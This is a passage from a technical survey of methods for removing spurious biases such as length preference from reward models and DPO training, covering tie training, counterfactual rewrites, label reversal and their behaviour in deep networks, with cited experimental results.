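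Crome's theory covers an ideal case in which each rewrite changes one causal attribute and nothing else. Under further assumptions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones. In practice they often affect length, so the ties have to deal with a problem that the theorem excludes.

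Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, instead edit answers to remove length differences. They start with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer is clearly longer, and have GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to match the length of the other answer in the pair without changing the meaning. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B but usually prefers B to shortened versions of A, they conclude that length decided the original comparison. This happened for 47% of the pairs, and for these they train on pairs in which B beats the shortened A. They also add pairs in which an original answer beats a version of the same length with worse content.

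All the added pairs are strict, so they combine a push with a penalty. But the two responses in each pair are about the same length, so in a log-linear model they barely affect the length weight. They can reduce the model's reliance on length only indirectly, by strengthening the weights on content. A tie between an answer and a shortened version of it would penalize length directly, but Kim and colleagues exclude ties from training.

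Fine-tuning on these pairs raised a length-biased reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on human comparisons where the preferred answer was much shorter. When Kim and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), accuracy stayed at 24.8%. Full fine-tuning can change a network's internal features, which a log-linear model keeps fixed, and this could explain how matched pairs reduced the length bias.

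A model that ignored length and guessed would also score about 50%. The fine-tuned reward model's accuracy on RewardBench was close to chance too, at 50.6%. Even so, a language model trained on its rewards wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained on the original reward model's rewards, and its length-adjusted win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was higher, at 37.2% compared with 19.0%.

The labels are the weak point of this method. Once the lengths match, a reward model labels which answer is better, and Kim and colleagues assume that only content affects the label. If that model also scores a confident tone higher, training on its labels pushes the final reward model to do the same.

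### Marks left by the generator

In half of Kim and colleagues' training data, an original answer is preferred to a degraded version of it written by GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini has a recognizable style, a reward model can rank these pairs correctly by giving that style lower scores.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analyse an extreme case in which one large model writes every preferred response and one small model writes every rejected response. Suppose a surface feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share p₁ of the large model's responses and a share p₂ of the small model's. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both or neither response has it, identifies the preferred response with probability

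½ + ½|p₁ − p₂|.

If a feature appears in p₁ = 70% of preferred responses and p₂ = 30% of rejected ones, guessing from that feature alone whether a response is preferred or rejected is right 70% of the time. The difference p₁ − p₂ is the mean feature difference between preferred and rejected responses, so it determines the push on that feature. Adding more data from the same two models does not change this push.

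Dataset-wide averages can hide the problem. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its other answers, and the small model does the reverse, the overall difference can be zero. Within each kind of question, the presence or absence of bullet points still predicts the preferred response 80% of the time, and a model that recognizes the kind of question can exploit this.

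Curci and colleagues compared data from single pairs of models with an established dataset in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. Training on the established dataset raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points. Using more generators without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the models they trained. With many generators, a stylistic habit appears sometimes in the preferred response and sometimes in the rejected one, so the training signals for and against it partly cancel. A bias remains if better models share the habit.

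Crome is partly protected from learning to favor or penalize its generator's style, because the generator writes both improved answers that win and degraded answers that lose. Balanced ties are safer, because even if one response in every tie comes from a generator with a distinctive style, the ties only make the model less sensitive to that style.

### Reversing labels to cancel a bias

*Style-Debiased DPO* deliberately uses pushes. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) wanted a language model to more accurately answer questions about documents it had trained on. They used reference answers as the preferred responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In one experiment, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so most pairs differed only in style. Ordinary DPO on these pairs would teach the model to imitate the style of the reference answers and avoid many correct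 answers.

Yamamoto and Kawahara have a language model judge whether each rejected answer is correct. Let p be the share of pairs in which it is wrong. These pairs keep their labels. In the others, the model's own answer becomes the winner, with weight

w = p/(1 − p).

If two pairs out of five contain a factual error, p = 0.4 and w = 2/3. The two pushes towards the reference style then cancel the three reversed pushes of 2/3 each, assuming the style difference is the same in every pair. If wrong answers were shorter than correct ones, for example, some push on length would remain.

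The proof covers only the start of training, when all margins are zero. To see what happens later, let f be the part of the margin that comes from facts and s the part that comes from style. Pairs with a factual error have margin f + s, and style-only pairs have margin s before the reversal. With L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), the average loss is

p·L(f + s) + (1 − p)·w·L(−s) = p[L(f + s) + L(−s)].

For a given f, this is smallest at s = −f/2. As the model learns the facts, the pairs with factual errors push less, but the reversed pairs keep pushing against the reference style. For p = 0.4, the table compares this with treating the style-only pairs as balanced ties, each with total weight one.

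| Factual margin f | Best style margin, reversed pairs | Best style margin, balanced ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.05 |

Reversed pairs remove the bias at the start of training but overcorrect later, whereas balanced ties leave an initial bias that fades as the factual margin grows. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit training partly to stay near the point where the pushes cancel. Balanced ties would be the safer choice for long training runs.

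On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test which the model answered without seeing the texts, accuracy was 56.2% before preference training and at most 56.5% with ordinary DPO. Style-Debiased DPO reached 59.2%, or 58.6% averaged over three runs. On AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while Style-Debiased DPO raised it to 98.2%. The main comparison does not include balanced ties, so it does not show whether reversing the labels works better than giving the style-only pairs no net preference.

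The judge's mistakes are more serious here than in tie training. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the reversed pair teaches the model to prefer that answer, whereas a balanced tie would only pull the two answers' implicit rewards together.

### Noise in embedding space

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, synthesize pairs without writing any text. They compress a language model's internal embedding of each response to 16 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and reconstruct it. They then add Gaussian noise to the compressed version, decode it into a new embedding and keep the original label. A small reward model trains on the original and synthetic embeddings.

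These are strict pairs with noisy inputs, so Wager and colleagues' result from an earlier section applies approximately. Suppose the reward is w·e, where e is the embedding, and let the matrix J describe how the decoded embedding changes with each of the 16 numbers. If the noise on the two responses is independent with variance η² and J is about the same for both, the added penalty is

σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · η²‖Jᵀw‖².

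The noise therefore penalizes at most 16 directions of the embedding, which the autoencoder learns. Its training includes a term that separates preferred responses from rejected ones, so some of these directions probably reflect quality. If the original winners tend to be long, the synthetic winners, which keep the original labels, will tend to be long too. The method helps make better use of a small dataset, but it cannot single out spurious features.

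Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps most of the original pair's true margin if the noise and the reconstruction error are small. Pairs with small margins are the most vulnerable, because a small error can make their labels wrong. Reconstruction also biases training if it changes preferred and rejected responses in systematically different ways. In their experiments with 1,000 original pairs, the method did better than generating new text and was 18 times faster.

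### The influence of one tie

Even correctly built ties differ in how much they help. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate what happens when a developer adds one balanced tie to a log-linear model that has already reached the minimum of its DPO loss on N strict pairs. They measure reliance on spurious features by the *spurious energy*,

E = θ̃_sᵀ Σ_ss θ̃_s,

which is the mean square of the spurious part of the margin over the strict pairs, before multiplying by β.

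Let d be the difference in spurious features between the tied responses, whose causal features are equal, and let m = βθ̃_s·d be the tie's margin. The gradient of the tie's loss is (β/2)tanh(m/2)d for the spurious weights and zero for the causal weights. Now add the tie with a small weight ε/N. At the new minimum, the gradients of the strict pairs and the tie must cancel. If H is the curvature matrix of the strict loss, this requires the weights to move by

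−(ε/N) H⁻¹ × (gradient of the tie).

Although the tie does not act on the causal weights, they also change, because the strict pairs refit them as the spurious weights move. Eliminating the causal weights, as in the earlier derivation of the optimum, replaces H with

K = H_ss − H_sc H_cc⁻¹ H_cs,

and the spurious weights move by −(ε/N)(β/2)tanh(m/2)K⁻¹d. Multiplying this by the slope of the energy, 2Σ_ssθ̃_s, gives the change in E. To first order, the energy falls by εA, where

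A = (β/2N) · tanh(m/2) · a, with a = 2θ̃_sᵀ Σ_ss K⁻¹ d.

The factor tanh(m/2) comes from the tie's pull, which is zero when the margin m is zero. The *alignment factor* a measures whether the resulting movement reduces the energy after the other weights are refitted to the strict pairs. If a and m have opposite signs, the influence A is negative and the tie makes the model rely more on spurious features.

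This can happen with two spurious features but not with one, because a and m always have the same sign when there is only one. In the earlier example with content, length and flattery, strict pairs alone gave a length weight of −0.05 and a flattery weight of 0.10. The table shows the influence of several possible ties in that model, with β = 1.

| Difference between the tied responses | Margin m | Alignment a | N × influence |
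|---|---|---|---|
| One is longer by 1 | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.001 |
| One is more flattering by 1 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 0.033 |
| One is longer by 1 and more flattering by 1 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.018 |
| One is longer by 1, the other more flattering by 1 | −0.15 | −1.20 | 0.045 |
| One is longer by 2 and more flattering by 1 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 |

The tie in the first row has the same side effect as the length-only ties in that example. If it raises the length weight by 0.010, fitting the strict pairs lowers the content weight by 0.009 and raises the flattery weight by 0.006. The length weight is then closer to zero, but the energy has risen from 0.0125 to 0.0128.

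To first order, the influences of several ties add together, so a developer who can add only k ties should choose the k with the largest influence. This approximation becomes less accurate as the ties gain weight. Two similar ties partly duplicate each other, because training on one shrinks the margin of the other.

### Choosing ties by their margins

Calculating the influence requires the curvature matrix and a list of the spurious features. The margin is much easier to calculate because it requires only the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to the two responses. Moya and colleagues therefore propose selecting the ties with the largest absolute margins.

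The justification relies on an assumption about the pool of ties. Moya and colleagues assume that the differences d follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance cΣ_ss, where c is any positive number. The ties must therefore vary the spurious features in the same proportions, and with the same correlations, as the strict pairs. For a Gaussian distribution, the average d among ties with a given margin m is proportional to m:

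E[d | m] = (m/β) · Σ_ssθ̃_s / (θ̃_sᵀΣ_ssθ̃_s).

Substituting this into the formula for A gives

E[A | m] = (λ/N) · m · tanh(m/2),

where λ = θ̃_sᵀΣ_ssK⁻¹Σ_ssθ̃_s / (θ̃_sᵀΣ_ssθ̃_s) is positive and the same for every tie. The function m·tanh(m/2) has the same value at m and −m and increases with the size of the margin. A large margin means a stronger pull and, on average, a better direction.

The result holds only on average. In the table above, the first and third ties have equally large margins, but one slightly increases the energy and the other clearly reduces it.

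The selection rule can fail completely if the pool does not meet the assumption. If the two responses in every tie in the example differ only in length, the influence of each tie is exactly −(1.14/N)·m·tanh(m/2). The ties with the largest margins then do the most harm, and the rule selects them first.

RRM's filter for neutrals is a similar rule, since a predicted probability of at least 70% for one response means an absolute log odds of at least 0.85. But the responses in a neutral can also differ in causal features, so a large margin may come from a difference that should affect the model's prediction. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not cover such ties.

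Moya and colleagues tested the theory on simulated log-linear models with ten causal and ten spurious features. Each of the five runs used 1,000 strict pairs and a pool of 500 ties. To make a tie, they took the winner of a strict pair and replaced its spurious features with those of a randomly chosen response. They then added each tie on its own, retrained the model to its exact minimum and measured the change in energy. The predicted influences had a relative error of 4.2%, and their signs were correct for 99.8% of the ties, including every tie that the theory predicted would increase the energy. When they sorted the ties into ten groups by absolute margin, the average effect in each group agreed with the formula for E[A | m] within its confidence interval.

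Selection still helped when many ties were added at full weight. On test data with reversed spurious correlations, the 100 ties with the largest margins gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones. Choosing ties by exact influence worked about as well as choosing them by margin, as expected when the pool varies all the spurious features. The next table gives accuracy on test data in which the spurious features carry no information.

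| Ties added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0% |
| 100 random ties | 77.1% |
| 100 ties with the largest margins | 80.2% |
| All 500 ties | 81.1% |

Adding all the ties lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% on data like the training set. This loss comes from the simulation's design, in which labels depend on a hidden quality score that the causal features measure with random error. The spurious features also track the score in the training data, so they help predict the winner even when the causal features are known. An ideal model for the training data would use them, but the ties remove this information, which becomes misleading once the correlations reverse. A later section covers the same selection rules in neural networks and language models.

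## Why the equivalence weakens in deep networks

In a deep network, as in a log-linear policy, a balanced tie is exactly a penalty on the margin of its own pair. A tie about length is less certain to penalize the length direction in general, because a deep network has no single length weight shared by all pairs. The tie's effect on other pairs depends on how the network computes length, how training changes that computation, and how long training lasts.

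### How far a tie reaches

Let w be the network's weights and w₀ the weights of the reference model, where DPO starts. Close to w₀, the margin of a pair is approximately linear in the weights:

m ≈ β d·(w − w₀), where d = ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, here at w₀. This is the DPO margin of a log-linear policy with d in place of the feature difference Δφ. For small margins, the tie therefore adds about

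log 2 + (β²/8)(d·(w − w₀))²

to the loss. This is a ridge penalty on a single direction, the difference between two gradients. The developer chooses the two responses, but the network determines d.

Now take a pair outside the training set, with gradient difference d′. One gradient step of size η on the tie changes the margin of this unseen pair by about

−η · ½tanh(m/2) · β² d·d′.

The quantity β² d·d′ is the *tangent kernel* of the two pairs. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, review the general rule that a training example changes the network's output at another input in proportion to the kernel between the two. If d and d′ are perpendicular, the tie has no effect on the unseen pair. If they point in opposite directions, shrinking the tie's margin increases the unseen pair's margin.

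For example, suppose that β = 1, all gradient differences have length 1, and earlier training on strict pairs has given the ties and an unseen pair margins of 1. The developer then trains on n ties alone until their margins are zero. If any two of these pairs, including the unseen one, have the same overlap ρ = d·d′, the unseen pair's margin falls to (1 − ρ)/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Overlap ρ | Unseen margin after 1 tie | After 10 ties | After 100 ties |
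|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When overlap is high, one tie removes most of the bias, as in a log-linear policy with a length feature. When overlap is low, many ties together can still remove it, provided their gradients all share the same small component. When overlap is zero, as in the lookup table from the first section, no number of ties helps.

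Two ties about length may overlap strongly if both concern cooking, but weakly if one concerns tax law instead. A developer who wants to penalize length in general should therefore vary the topic of the ties. The penalty also grows with the square of the size of d, so a tie between two responses with nearly the same gradient adds little curvature.

### Features that move during training

The formulas above use gradients at the starting weights. In very wide networks with a suitable scaling of the weights, the tangent kernel stays constant during training, so the linear description remains accurate. In ordinary networks the gradients change, and the penalized direction changes with them. At any point in training, the curvature that a balanced tie adds is exactly

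σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) ∇m∇mᵀ + ½tanh(m/2) ∇²m,

where ∇²m is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. A log-linear policy has only the first part, with a constant ∇m. In a deep network ∇m varies, and the second part can have either sign when the margin is not zero.

A network with two weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose the reward is

r = a(content + c · length).

The weight c determines how much length contributes to a hidden feature, and the weight a determines how strongly the reward depends on that feature. If two responses labeled as a tie differ only by one unit of length, their rewards differ by ac. Reducing either weight to zero removes this difference, but reducing a also makes the model less sensitive to content.

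Gradient descent in small steps keeps a² − c² constant here. This constant gives the final content weight when the developer trains on the tie alone. The last column shows the prediction from linearizing the network at its starting weights. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) uses the same property to analyse deeper products of weights.

| Starting a | Starting c | Starting tie margin | Final content weight a | Linear prediction |
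|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |

All three networks start with the same margin on the tie. In the first, the tie removes length from the hidden feature and leaves content almost untouched. In the other two, the network also stops responding to content. A developer would normally train on strict pairs at the same time, and these would oppose the fall in a and make c fall instead. The hidden feature then becomes a purer measure of content, which also changes any other output that uses it. But the design of the ties no longer guarantees that, apart from the refitting described earlier, they leave the causal weights unchanged.

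Training can also determine which features a network learns. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that detects cows. Most cow photographs contain grass, and most of the cows face right. The network may learn to detect grass and right-facing cows, and memorize the few remaining photographs. Mirroring the photographs makes left-facing cows as common as right-facing ones, so the network learns both. It doesn't necessarily become invariant to mirroring on other images.

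The theorem concerns a two-layer network that classifies inputs made of several patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, some of them rare, and another contains strong random noise. The time the network needs to learn a feature is inversely proportional to ρ, the share of examples that contain it. Memorizing an example through its noise takes time proportional to n/s^q, where n is the number of examples, s the strength of the noise and q a constant of the network. The network therefore learns a feature only if nρ, the number of examples that contain it, is large compared with s^q. Below that threshold, it first memorizes the examples that contain the feature. Augmentation that turns each feature into all the others gives every feature n examples, which brings the rare ones above the threshold.

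The theorem assumes very high-dimensional inputs and a particular activation function. Shen and colleagues also show that linear models memorize noise only when it is much stronger than the noise non-linear networks memorize, so augmentation helps non-linear networks in more cases. They argue in a sketch, not a proof, that a network learns a spurious feature at a speed that depends on how much more often the feature occurs in one class than in the other. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, they inserted a spurious feature and moved it at random by up to two pixels in each pass through the data. Moving the feature made it harder to learn and significantly improved test performance, although the other pixels stayed the same.

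Balanced ties have no effect until the margins move away from zero, so they cannot slow the learning of a spurious feature at the start of training. Strict pairs in which the response with the spurious feature loses do reduce the initial push toward that feature. If the first few hundred steps determine which features a network learns, the two kinds of pair could produce different networks even when they have the same optimum in a log-linear analysis.

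### Memorized ties

A log-linear policy with five spurious features has only five spurious weights, so five ties in independent directions constrain all of them. A language model with billions of weights can satisfy thousands of ties and remain almost unconstrained elsewhere. For example, it can learn to score the two responses in each training tie equally but still favour longer answers on other prompts.

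Suppose the model has one shared length weight s and, for each tie, a private feature that occurs in no other pair, for example one that responds to an unusual phrase in one of the responses. The margin of tie i is s + cᵢ, where cᵢ is the weight of its private feature. The training data also contain strict pairs that favour s = 1. At the minimum of the total loss, s = 1 and every cᵢ = −1, so every tie has zero margin and the length weight is the same as it would be without the ties.

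Training reaches this minimum slowly, because every tie contributes to the gradient for s but only one contributes to the gradient for each cᵢ. The table shows the length weight for 100 strict pairs and 100 balanced ties, in the quadratic approximation, with all weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.01. For comparison, the explicit penalty is s²/8 per tie.

| Training steps | Length weight with ties | Length weight with explicit penalty |
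|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For the first few dozen steps, the ties work almost like a penalty on the length weight. As the network memorizes them, the length bias returns. The training loss falls throughout, so it can't be used to detect this change.

A penalty on m² over the same ties would also fail, because the network could satisfy it through the same private features. Only a penalty on the length weight itself avoids the problem, but in a real network the developer would first have to find the weights that represent length.

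Shen and colleagues' result suggests that gradient descent memorizes examples when common features don't explain their labels. Dhifallah and Lu's random feature models, described earlier, could also fit every noisy copy of their training data. Three measures should help in the example above. Adding more ties strengthens the shared pull relative to the private ones. Stopping training early preserves the first phase. If the developer generates new ties throughout training and uses each one only once, a private feature learned from one tie doesn't help with the next.

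Memorization is worse if each tie has one fixed random label, because the network can then learn that label through the private feature.

### Errors, large edits and higher-order terms

Edited strict pairs rely on more assumptions than ties do, because they act as a slope penalty only under Bishop's conditions of small changes, plentiful data and a sufficiently flexible model. For a strict pair with margin m, the expansion from the section on noisy inputs becomes

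½η²(1 − σ(m)) · [σ(m)m′² − m″],

where η² is the variance of the edits, and m′ and m″ are the first and second derivatives of the margin along the edit. The slope penalty is the part with m′². If judges compared the same two responses many times and the model matched their average verdict, the part with m″ would cancel. Most preference datasets contain a single verdict per pair, so it remains.

With squared error, a network that fits every training outcome removes the unwanted term and keeps the penalty. With the logistic loss, the factor 1 − σ(m) multiplies both terms, so they shrink together as the margin grows, and the unwanted term never becomes negligible compared with the penalty. If the margin curves upward strongly enough along the edit, adding edited copies lowers the loss and encourages more curvature.

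Balanced ties avoid this difficulty. Because both labels have equal weight, the coefficient of the second-derivative term is ½tanh(m/2), which is zero when the margin m is zero. At that margin, the coefficient of the squared slope is ¼. For ties, Bishop's cancellation follows from the labelling and does not depend on how well the network fits the data.

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* measures how large the neglected terms are in practice. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) add Gaussian noise to the inputs and to every hidden layer, and split the average increase in the loss into an explicit penalty and a remainder. In the two-class case with score s, the split is

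½σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) Σₖ ηₖ²‖∇ₖs‖² + remainder,

where ηₖ² is the variance of the noise at layer k and ∇ₖs is the gradient of the score with respect to that layer's activations. The penalty falls most heavily on the layers near the output, since their slopes enter the gradients of all the layers before them.

The remainder contains the higher derivatives of the network and of the loss. It includes Bishop's second-derivative term, which, like the penalty, is proportional to ηₖ², so reducing the noise does not make it small relative to the penalty. This term is small only if the network is close to linear over the range of the noise.

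Camuto and colleagues found that the penalty was larger than the remainder in networks with six layers of 256 units. This was true at all 250 random initializations they tested, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and during the first 100 training steps of ten networks. On photographs of house numbers, networks trained with the penalty alone and networks trained with noise had similar test losses throughout training. The penalty is therefore a good approximation for these networks, but the direct measurements of the remainder cover only the start of training.

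A text edit such as adding a paragraph changes many words at once, so the difference in reward between the original and the edited response may have little to do with the slope of the reward. The penalty from a tie remains exact, because it depends on the actual difference between the two rewards, but equal rewards for one edit no longer imply equal rewards for edits of other sizes. Suppose a network gives equal rewards to an answer of 100 words and one of 300, but a higher reward to one of 200. A tie between the shortest and longest versions has zero margin and leaves the preference for medium length intact. In a log-linear policy with length as a feature, equal rewards at two lengths would imply equal rewards at all lengths. The obvious remedy is to add ties at several lengths.

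### Random labels and early stopping

Two methods with the same average loss can still train a network differently. Suppose the software draws a new random label each time it shows the network a tie. The average gradient is the same as for a balanced tie, but at a margin of zero each label still has a gradient of ½∇m in one direction or the other. These gradients keep moving the network back and forth along the direction that the tie should suppress. If ∇m has length 1, the tie's margin fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.22 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.07 at 0.01.

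In a deep network, this noise can also have a lasting effect on the weights. Ginsburg studied networks where each layer is a single weight, so many combinations of weights give the same product. If the training steps are infinitely small, noise on the inputs does not push the weights toward any particular one of these combinations. With steps of finite size, it gradually evens out the weights, as an explicit penalty on their squares would. The noise from training on random batches has the same effect, and Ginsburg shows that part of this batch noise acts like noise on the labels.

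The two-weight reward from earlier behaves similarly. A step of size η multiplies a² − c² by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. With a balanced tie, g approaches zero and the weights settle, but with fresh random labels g stays near +½ or −½, so a² − c² keeps shrinking. Starting from a = 1.94 and c = 0, the end point in the first row of the table above, another 1,000 steps of size 0.1 on the randomly labelled tie alone reduce the content weight to about 0.6. With steps of 0.01, it is still 1.91. Showing both labels in the same batch removes the effect.

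Early stopping also shrinks a model's weights, but it doesn't spread the shrinkage across directions as a ridge penalty does. If the loss has curvature λ along some direction, a ridge penalty with curvature k keeps a share λ/(λ + k) of the unpenalized weight. Gradient descent from zero, stopped at time t, reaches a share 1 − e^(−λt). In the table, k = 1 and t is chosen so that the two shares are equal at λ = 1.

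| Curvature λ of the loss | Share of weight with ridge | Share of weight with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Early stopping does little to limit what a model learns along a direction in which the training pairs vary a lot. If length differs widely among the strict pairs, the model may learn most of its length bias before training ends, in which case the developer needs ties or a penalty to reduce it.

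A run can also be too short for ties to matter. Suppose the strict pairs push a length weight upward with strength 1 and curvature 1, and the ties add another unit of curvature. The final weight is 1 without ties and 0.5 with them, but the weights are 0.095 and 0.091 at time 0.1, and 0.63 and 0.43 at time 1. An explicit ridge penalty would act just as slowly, because its slope is also zero at the starting point. Ties therefore work best in runs long enough for their curvature to matter but too short for the network to memorize them.

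### What networks learn from transformed data

Research on images gives some idea of how far learned invariance extends beyond the training data. The most favourable result is for *deep ensembles*, which average the outputs of networks that have the same architecture but different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel prove that if each network is infinitely wide and trains on every transformed version of its data, the average is exactly invariant at every point in training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

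The proof uses the tangent kernel. For a fully connected network, the kernel between two inputs doesn't change when both are rotated together. Rotating a test image therefore has the same effect as rotating all the training images the other way. The training set already contains every rotation, so this only reorders the images and their matching labels, and the prediction stays the same.

The individual networks in an ensemble need not be invariant. In one experiment, Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid rotates by 90 degrees. On inputs unlike the training data, the predictions of single networks varied across rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. In another experiment, they trained networks on images of clothing in four orientations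 and tested them on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer for 3.85 of the four orientations on average, compared with 3.41 for single networks.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that infinite width is not necessary, and its result also covers training on random batches with random transformations. (Equivariance generalizes invariance by letting the output change predictably with the input.) But the result still concerns the average over starting weights, whereas preference training usually starts from one pretrained model and produces one model. The pretrained model may already favour long answers, in which case the symmetry the proofs require is missing.

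*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compares augmentation, an explicit penalty on changes in the output, and an architecture that is invariant by construction, all for single networks. The networks have several layers but no activation functions, and a narrow layer limits what they can represent. With squared error and a complete set of rotations, augmentation has the same optimum as the invariant architecture, while a penalty approaches that optimum only as its strength goes to infinity. The earlier example of the two essay graders showed the same difference.

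Duan and Montúfar confirmed this with 1,000 small images of digits in four orientations. With augmentation, the non-invariant part of the network's weights first grew and then shrank towards zero, whereas with a penalty of fixed strength it stayed above zero. A finite number of balanced ties is like the penalty here, because strict pairs that favour length keep the tied margins slightly away from zero. They warn that the three optima generally differ for richer networks or other losses, and report that invariance was harder for more expressive models to learn from data.

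*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* gives an example of such a failure. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small five-layer networks to recognize digits in four orientations. One network had an invariant first layer, one relied on augmentation, and one combined augmentation with a penalty on the squared difference between its outputs for an image and its rotated version. The table also shows how similar the image regions each network used to classify digits were across orientations, where 1 means identical regions.

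| Network | Accuracy | Change in outputs under rotation | Similarity of decisive regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant by construction | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The augmented network classified rotated digits almost as accurately as the invariant one, but it had learned separate features for each orientation. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with images of clothing, the augmented network's invariance deteriorated quickly, even with a small share of clothing, while the network with the penalty kept its invariance.

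The penalty in this experiment has the same form as the loss on a balanced tie between the original and rotated images when margins are small. Rotated copies that keep the original label correspond to edited strict pairs. By analogy, ties between a response and its edited version should produce invariance more reliably than edited copies of strict pairs. The evidence is indirect because it comes from small image classifiers and squared differences between outputs.

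The penalty also reduced accuracy, by 6 percentage points for rotations and by 3 in a similar experiment with shifted images. Moskalev and colleagues found that the penalized networks had become less sensitive to every change in the input, not only to rotation. This resembles the two-weight reward, which could satisfy a length tie by ignoring content. Their supporting theorem, which covers linear networks, shows only that minimizing the penalty never increases the network's maximum sensitivity. In a linear network, the penalty changes sensitivity only in the penalized direction. The general loss of sensitivity is therefore an experimental result, and it may depend on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers increased until the similarity score reached 0.95.

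### Short fine-tuning runs

The linear picture is most plausible when a pretrained model gets only a short run of preference training. The model already represents many properties of a text, and changing how strongly it relies on them may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. If the weights move little, the gradients also change little, and ties penalize nearly the same directions throughout training. The model also has less time to memorize in a short run.

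Moya and colleagues present their theory as a guide for designing ties and do not claim that its formulas hold for deep networks. They report that ties reduced reliance on spurious features in a neural network and a small language model whose margins lay outside the local regime. These results agree qualitatively with the theory, but they do not establish that the ties worked by adding curvature along fixed directions.

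The network can also leave its linear range while the margin m is still small enough for the loss to be close to quadratic. The linear approximation of the network requires a small change in the weights, which a small margin does not guarantee. In DPO with a small β, even a small margin can mean a large change in the odds between two responses. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means the odds change by a factor of about 22,000, which may require a large change in the network.

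A developer can check for several of these problems by holding some ties out of training. If the margins are close to zero on the training ties but large on the held-out ones, the network has memorized the training ties or their effect doesn't extend far enough beyond them. Comparing held-out ties on familiar and new topics helps distinguish the two, because memorization leaves large margins on familiar topics as well. If the margins are large on the training ties too, the run was too short or the ties had too little weight. If the margins have collapsed both on the ties and on strict pairs with a clear difference in content, the network has become less sensitive in general, and a developer who measured only length bias would mistake this for success.

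## Experiments on neural networks and language models

The theory of tie training assumes fixed features and small margins. Neural networks and language models usually have neither, so experiments are needed to determine whether ties still help them. The two papers on tie training test this with artificial correlations, which the researchers can remove or reverse after training.

### A small network

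Moya and colleagues first trained a small network to rank items by a hidden quality score. Ten causal features measure each item's quality with some error, and eleven spurious features correlate with it in the training data. A second network with fixed random weights mixes all the features together, so the trained network never receives any of them separately.

After training on strict pairs alone, the network chose the better item in only about 25% of test pairs with reversed correlations. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% on the larger training sets.

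The failure of extra strict data follows from the design of the experiment. One spurious feature equals six times the quality score, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, while each causal feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating quality from that spurious feature alone gives about a thirteenth of the error of estimating it from all ten causal features. Even with unlimited data, the best predictor for the training distribution would rely on the spurious feature. The experiment therefore confirms that more data of the same kind does not remove a model's reliance on a cue that is informative in training. It does not settle the case disputed earlier, in which the causal features fully explain the labels.

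Ties made little difference on the smallest training sets. Moya and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, but these runs were also short. With batches of 1,024 pairs and eight passes through the data, 2,000 pairs allow only 16 training steps, compared with 1,000 steps for 128,000 pairs. A balanced tie has no effect until its margin moves away from zero, so 16 steps may be too few for ties to make a difference.

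Each tie paired an item with a copy in which every spurious feature had the opposite sign. The test reverses the same features, which makes this a favourable case for ties. The network trained with ties still relied partly on spurious features. Its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher on pairs where these features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted, compared with about 70 points without ties. With a 45-point gap, accuracy on the conflicting pairs can be at most 55%, so this measure and the 70% accuracy must come from different test pairs or different training runs.

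### Choosing between two hotels

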